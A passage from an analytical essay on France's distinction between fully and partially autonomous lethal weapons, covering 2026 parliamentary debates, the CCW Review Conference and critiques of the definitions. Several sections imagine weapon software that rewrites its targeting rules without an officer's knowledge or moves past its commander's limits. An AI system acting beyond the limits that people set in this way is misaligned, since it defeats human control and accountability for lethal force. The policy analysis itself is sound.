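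The exemption was muddled, but it helped Pribetich, who had his own doubts about the distinction, win support from parties that wanted different things. When the foreign affairs committee examined the text on 15 July, Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq of the centre-right Horizons group distinguished banning fully autonomous weapons from banning every weapon with some autonomy, and said her group would vote for the resolution provided it kept this balance. Ledoux welcomed the European affairs committee's work in clarifying the distinction. Michel Guiniot of the far-right Rassemblement National supported the text as an extension of France's opposition to SALA since 2019, while the Greens and La France insoumise wanted firm limits on military AI more generally.

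The committee adopted the resolution with every vote cast in favour, though the record lists only twelve members as present. Deputies added references to the January 2025 opinion and the Paris declaration, and replaced the rolling text of May 2025 with the version of 5 June 2026. They also restored the word "lethal" to the title, which Guiniot said would keep support equipment with some autonomy outside the treaty. The amendments they debated did not change the SALIA exemption, and they adopted two other amendments without discussion. The chair said the resolution would become final without a plenary debate unless someone requested one within fifteen clear days of its publication.

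The June text ends with a request for a public and transparent clarification of France's position on integrating autonomy into lethal weapons. The committee had published its two definitions five years earlier, but deputies still did not think the government had explained how it would apply them.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate was due to expire at the end of 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what would follow. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that an expert group draft a protocol during twenty-five days of negotiations in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). France did not sponsor the proposal.

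Russia stalled the opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the following days in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold writes that a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028, and that the United States and Russia then weakened the text step by step. On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

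At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still gave states a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30.

The 128 parties agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be viewed less favorably. Any eventual rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Accounts differ somewhat on who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations, while according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree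 to more talks* (2026), the text was weakened by opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Løvold also blames both countries, but the last-minute refusals he describes were Russia's.

France's part is harder to establish. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a brief summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists France with Britain, Germany and the United States among the states that "also resisted being bound". This is weak, second-hand evidence, and it does not specify what France objected to. It also conflicts with Pribetich's description of France as a supporter of a binding instrument, unless France accepted the principle but not the terms offered that week.

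The outcome was a setback for the two-tier approach, regardless of what France did. That approach calls for "prohibitions and restrictions", and the new mandate doesn't commit to either. The mandate also keeps the consensus rule, so France can block any definition that would ban SALIA, which P6 advises against accepting, but Russia or the United States can just as easily block a ban on SALA.

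## Does the line between SALA and SALIA hold?

The distinction between SALA and SALIA is fairly clear on paper. Its critics object mainly that it permits nearly all the weapons armies are building, and that a permitted weapon could become fully autonomous without looking any different. Others worry instead that France will hold back while its rivals do not.

### Does the ban touch any real weapon?

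The most common objection is that an army loses nothing by giving up a weapon that does not exist and may be impossible. The evidence for this comes from the Defence Ethics Committee itself, which noted that SALA, as France then defined them, did not yet exist (para 46), and that some experts call self-modifying programming an oxymoron (note 7).

The same arsenals look very different under the ICRC's broader definition. Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) reports that military autonomy already exists at every stage of an attack, including selecting and striking targets.

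In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard found that states and international organisations focus on different features when they define these weapons, which makes agreement on rules harder. They proposed a neutral definition based on autonomy, ability to adapt, human control and purpose. Under it, an autonomous weapon may be able to change its own rules but does not have to be, whereas the French committee made this ability a condition for classing a weapon as a SALA.

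Views on whether SALA exist have shifted since 2021, partly because people use the word differently. FMES (2025), a strategic studies foundation in Toulon, said that deputies had thought in 2020 that such systems did not exist, but that this was now hard to claim. Pribetich wrote in June 2026 that fully autonomous systems in the strict sense were still limited, and that people disputed whether any were operational. A month later Michel Guiniot, citing Ukraine's embassy, told deputies that robots of this type had been working since 2024 outside any legal framework. But under para 52, a robot that chooses and attacks its own targets is a SALA only if it can also change its rules beyond its framework.

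The charge of "oxymoron" is the weaker half of the objection, because machine-learning software adjusts itself in response to data, and the committee accepts in para 118 that a weapon's software may change the weapon's rules during a mission.

A ban can also be useful before a weapon exists. In 1995 the CCW's members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before they were in general use. The committee expected SALA to become feasible in the medium term, and a government can renounce a weapon more easily before an industry depends on it. That industry is growing. In July 2026 Pribetich told deputies that Helsing, a military AI software and drone company founded in 2021, had just raised €1.6 billion. The ban isn't pointless just because France gave up no existing capability.

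### Weapons that are neither

Two invented weapons, each meeting only one of the two conditions for a SALA, are a useful test of the definitions.

A weapon can be neither a SALA nor a SALIA. For example, an army might install a gun on its frontier that recognises people and fires at anyone who enters a strip of land, then leave it on for years without any officer reassessing the situation. The gun would not be a SALA, because it cannot change its rules, and it would not be a SALIA, because command has not assessed the situation and set a time limit.

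The second weapon is a drone that commanders send to attack tanks. Between missions, its software rewrites its targeting rules to include lorries, as its designers intended. An officer assesses the situation before each flight but does not know about the change. Because of this assessment, the drone does not meet the definition of a SALA. It also breaches G6, because it can leave its framework on its own.

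In paragraph 55, the committee describes SALA more loosely, as weapons whose software can change its own decision rules and go beyond its specifications. That description would include the drone but still not the gun. Leaving out the gun is more worrying, because an army could build it today. Frédéric Petit, a centrist deputy, reminded colleagues in July 2026 that questions about automatic killing go back to the Iron Curtain.

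P2 requires human responsibility whether or not people call a weapon autonomous, so France could not deploy either SALA or SALIA in good conscience. But the flat refusal in P3 applies only to SALA. The broader safeguards in WP.4 narrow this difference between the two.

### The committee's own exceptions

In para 55, the committee also writes that it cannot rule out exceptional cases in which "overriding the specifications" would bring an operational advantage and so be acceptable to military command. If this means that the machine may override its own limits and its commander may approve afterwards, the committee would be allowing the weapon it rejects in P3. More plausibly, the committee means that a commander may decide to lift a SALIA's limits, which fits G6 and G7. But engineers would then have to build weapons with limits that a commander can lift.

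Learning software is a more serious problem. Para 118 allows a SALIA to carry software that can change its own rules, or another SALIA's, during a mission. A weapon that can change its rules is therefore a SALA only if the changes can take it beyond its framework, and it is not always clear when they do.

Suppose a drone is hunting tanks in a ten-kilometre square for two hours. During the mission, it learns that the enemy hides tanks under branches and netting, and adjusts its recognition software accordingly. It stays inside the square, keeps to the two hours and attacks only what it classifies as a tank. But the adjustment has changed what counts as a tank under its orders, which may now include a tractor under a net, and no officer has assessed that change.

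The committee's guidelines do little about this. G8 restricts which missions one SALIA may assign to another, but not which rules a SALIA may rewrite. G9 proposes no conditions of its own for learning during a mission. The committee prefers off-line learning, but no guideline requires it. Off-line learning would largely solve the problem because engineers could test the changed software before soldiers used it. The line would be much firmer if the committee had made off-line learning part of the definition of a SALIA.

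Para 122 leaves open whether a SALIA may open fire at all, while the definition lists engagement among a SALIA's possible tasks. This weakens the distinction less than it appears to, because the two are compatible if the definition only describes a category and a risk analysis decides whether a particular weapon in it is acceptable. Supporters of the distinction can easily forget that, in that case, calling a weapon a SALIA does not amount to approving it.

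### Switching over in wartime

Pribetich called the French criterion too formal and said states could circumvent it. Once a legal or technical threshold exists, he argued, states have an incentive to build weapons just below it while keeping the ability to switch them quickly to greater autonomy. He had no doubt that they would do so in a war. He compared this to thresholds in the nuclear field, though he admitted the analogy was imperfect.

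The analogy probably understates the problem. To turn reactor fuel into bomb material, a state must enrich it further, which takes time and equipment that inspectors can look for. A SALIA that already finds, chooses and attacks targets may need only a change to its software limits to become a SALA, and it would look the same to an inspector afterwards. If it has a built-in way for commanders to lift those limits, as para 55 seems to assume, the switch could be very quick.

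The committee anticipated part of this. The technical safeguards in P5, the regulated process in G18 and a fresh legal review would slow down a French officer who wanted to switch a weapon to full autonomy. But the French authorities would be checking their own compliance, so other states would have to trust them.

Pribetich's objection applies to other definitions too. A weapon that needs an operator's approval for each shot falls outside the ICRC's definition, but an army could remove that step with a software change. His objection is therefore a strong argument for verification, but a weaker one against the French definition in particular. Pribetich preferred a test that combines several elements: whether the weapon selects and engages a target without a human appraisal at the relevant moment, whether its real-time analysis makes it unpredictable, and whether investigators can still trace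 the decision. This test would be harder to evade than a single threshold, but states would argue over every part of it, starting with whether the relevant moment is the launch or the shot.

### Command at machine speed

A weapon may still count as a SALIA even if humans command it in name only. Pribetich expects the human role to become more of a formality as operations speed up, until people merely validate decisions that machines have largely prepared.

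Deputies on the left cited the war in Gaza as evidence. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of 15 July 2026, Aurélien Saintoul referred to an article by the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz on Lavender and Gospel, programs the Israeli army used to propose targets. Saintoul said that people had sometimes approved the proposed strikes in twenty seconds. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green deputy, added that officers trusted the technology so much, and were under such pressure to strike quickly, that they skipped the checks.

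Lavender and Gospel are only indirect evidence about SALIA, because they are decision-support software, which the committee left out of its opinion. They also pose a problem for critics who want a person to approve every attack, because people did approve the attacks in Gaza. A commander who spends an hour choosing an area, a type of target and a time limit may exercise more judgement than an operator who has twenty seconds to approve each strike. This is the best argument for the committee's model, in which human control means supervising "high-level goals" rather than each combat action (para 132). The model is weakest when the situation changes after the commander has assessed it, for instance if refugees enter the area.

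Pribetich told deputies that human control of an AI system is effective only if the person:

- understands well enough how the system works and where its limits lie;
- can monitor its results and detect errors;
- has the time and means to intervene;
- has the power to change, ignore or stop its decisions.

A SALIA that defends a ship against very fast missiles cannot meet the requirement that its operator have time to deliberate. At five times the speed of sound, a missile travels about 1.7 kilometres per second near sea level, so it would cover about 34 kilometres while an operator deliberated for twenty seconds. People can control such a weapon only through the decisions they make beforehand. They may also find it difficult to understand. The committee concedes that the correlations found by learning algorithms are mostly meaningless to people, which makes the results hard to explain (para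 86).

The committee also listed the risk that faster reactions would lead to the "gradual extraction of human beings" (para 101). Yet its definition sets no standard for how thoroughly a commander must assess the situation or how tightly they must limit the weapon. A commander could give a SALIA a vast area and a vague target after a cursory assessment. This objection largely succeeds, because we can infer little about the quality of command over a weapon from its classification as a SALIA.

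### Did France loosen the line in 2025?

Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° AE1*, credit the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde with noticing a shift in guideline 6 of the committee's 2025 opinion, which deals with adjustable automation. Roumégas likewise complained that French doctrine was not clear enough about weapons whose automation varies with circumstances.

But the idea predates 2025. In para 116 of its 2021 opinion, the committee had already written that command defines the degree of control "for each piece of equipment and each context", as it does with current weapons. In para 56, it also gave particular importance to the delegation of authority. This supports Pribetich's view that the later opinion continued the earlier one. The main change was that the committee turned a remark about existing practice into a recommendation.

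Roumégas still has a point, and it also applies to the 2021 opinion. A weapon can be a SALIA whether it waits for approval before each shot or fires freely inside its area. An army could switch it from one mode to the other without bringing it close to being a SALA, so the French terms do not capture the change that matters most to many critics.

### Confusion in the treaty talks

The Communist deputy Jean-Paul Lecoq (2026), in *Amendement n° AE9*, proposed deleting the exemption for SALIA from the National Assembly's resolution. He argued that the distinction could cause confusion, that the rolling text of 5 June 2026 did not contain it, and that it was no longer central to the negotiations. Lecoq was absent when the foreign affairs committee met on 15 July, and nobody moved the amendment, so deputies never debated it. The amendment could have lost the resolution votes on the centre right.

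There is good evidence of confusion about the distinction. In a draft resolution written after the French opinion, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) used the acronym SALA with the ICRC's definition, which covers many weapons that France would call SALIA. The French government presented SALIA as systems whose development and use need regulation, in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, which is hard to reconcile with the deputies' exemption. EGE's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre* describes a perception that the distinction is a form of strategic vagueness. The report is a weak source because master's students wrote it, but the perception is understandable.

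On 10 November 2026, six days before the Review Conference opened, France's national human rights commission (CNCDH, 2026) called on France to press for an additional protocol to the CCW and made recommendations on its content. The commission's announcement refers to "autonomous weapon systems" (SAA) rather than SALA or SALIA. This shows that a French institution can argue for a treaty without using the French definition, although the announcement does not criticise that definition.

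Lecoq was right about the acronym but went too far about the idea behind it. The two-tier approach still needs a line between prohibited and regulated weapons, which negotiators could draw without the French names.

### The cost of restraint

FMES fears that naivety could give France's rivals a decisive lead. The Defence Ethics Committee shared some of this concern (para 78). Some groups in the National Assembly also warned that overly strict rules could weaken European defence or slow innovation.

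Refusing SALA has probably not held France back much so far. Theatrum Belli's *Guerre des drones*, an account of a Senate report, describes French progress on military AI as insufficient, despite a new defence AI agency, a supercomputer that entered service in September 2025 and plans for a robotic combat unit by 2027. It also lists only 31 counter-drone systems and 150 jamming rifles. The ban does not prevent France from buying more of either, and France already uses SALIA, according to the same account.

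The conditions on SALIA could put France at a greater disadvantage. In the example of the desert base with jammed radios, an enemy without a rule like G7 could have attacked the truck at once. A wider framework would reduce this disadvantage but also loosen control. The ICRC argues that common rules would help weapon designers avoid costly redesigns and legal risks.

### A ban that military powers might accept

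Another argument for the narrow definition is diplomatic. In their 2020 report, which the committee quotes in note 8, the deputies observed that major military powers prefer restrictive definitions. Vincent Ledoux warned in July 2026 that an ambitious treaty might attract only states already convinced. A narrow ban that the United States, Russia and China accepted would at least bind the states most capable of building SALA. All three have joined the ban on blinding lasers, which is also narrow because it does not cover blinding as a side effect of other military lasers.

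Laurent Mazaury, another centrist deputy, disagreed. He argued that treaties change the rules of the game even when some states refuse to join, and cited anti-personnel mines and chemical weapons. The mine treaty is the stronger example, because many states gave up their mines even though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

The Review Conference of November 2026 was discouraging for the narrow approach too. *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* (Loupia, 2026) attributes the conference's weak result to pressure from Moscow. Delegates were not deciding on a ban limited to SALA, so Russia might still accept one, but Russia's reported objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" would apply to even the narrowest ban.

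Military powers would also most readily accept a ban on SALA that affected nothing they planned to build. Such a treaty would be worth having if it came with binding limits on SALIA, like the controls France proposed in WP.4, but without them it would mainly protect the weapons that armies already want.
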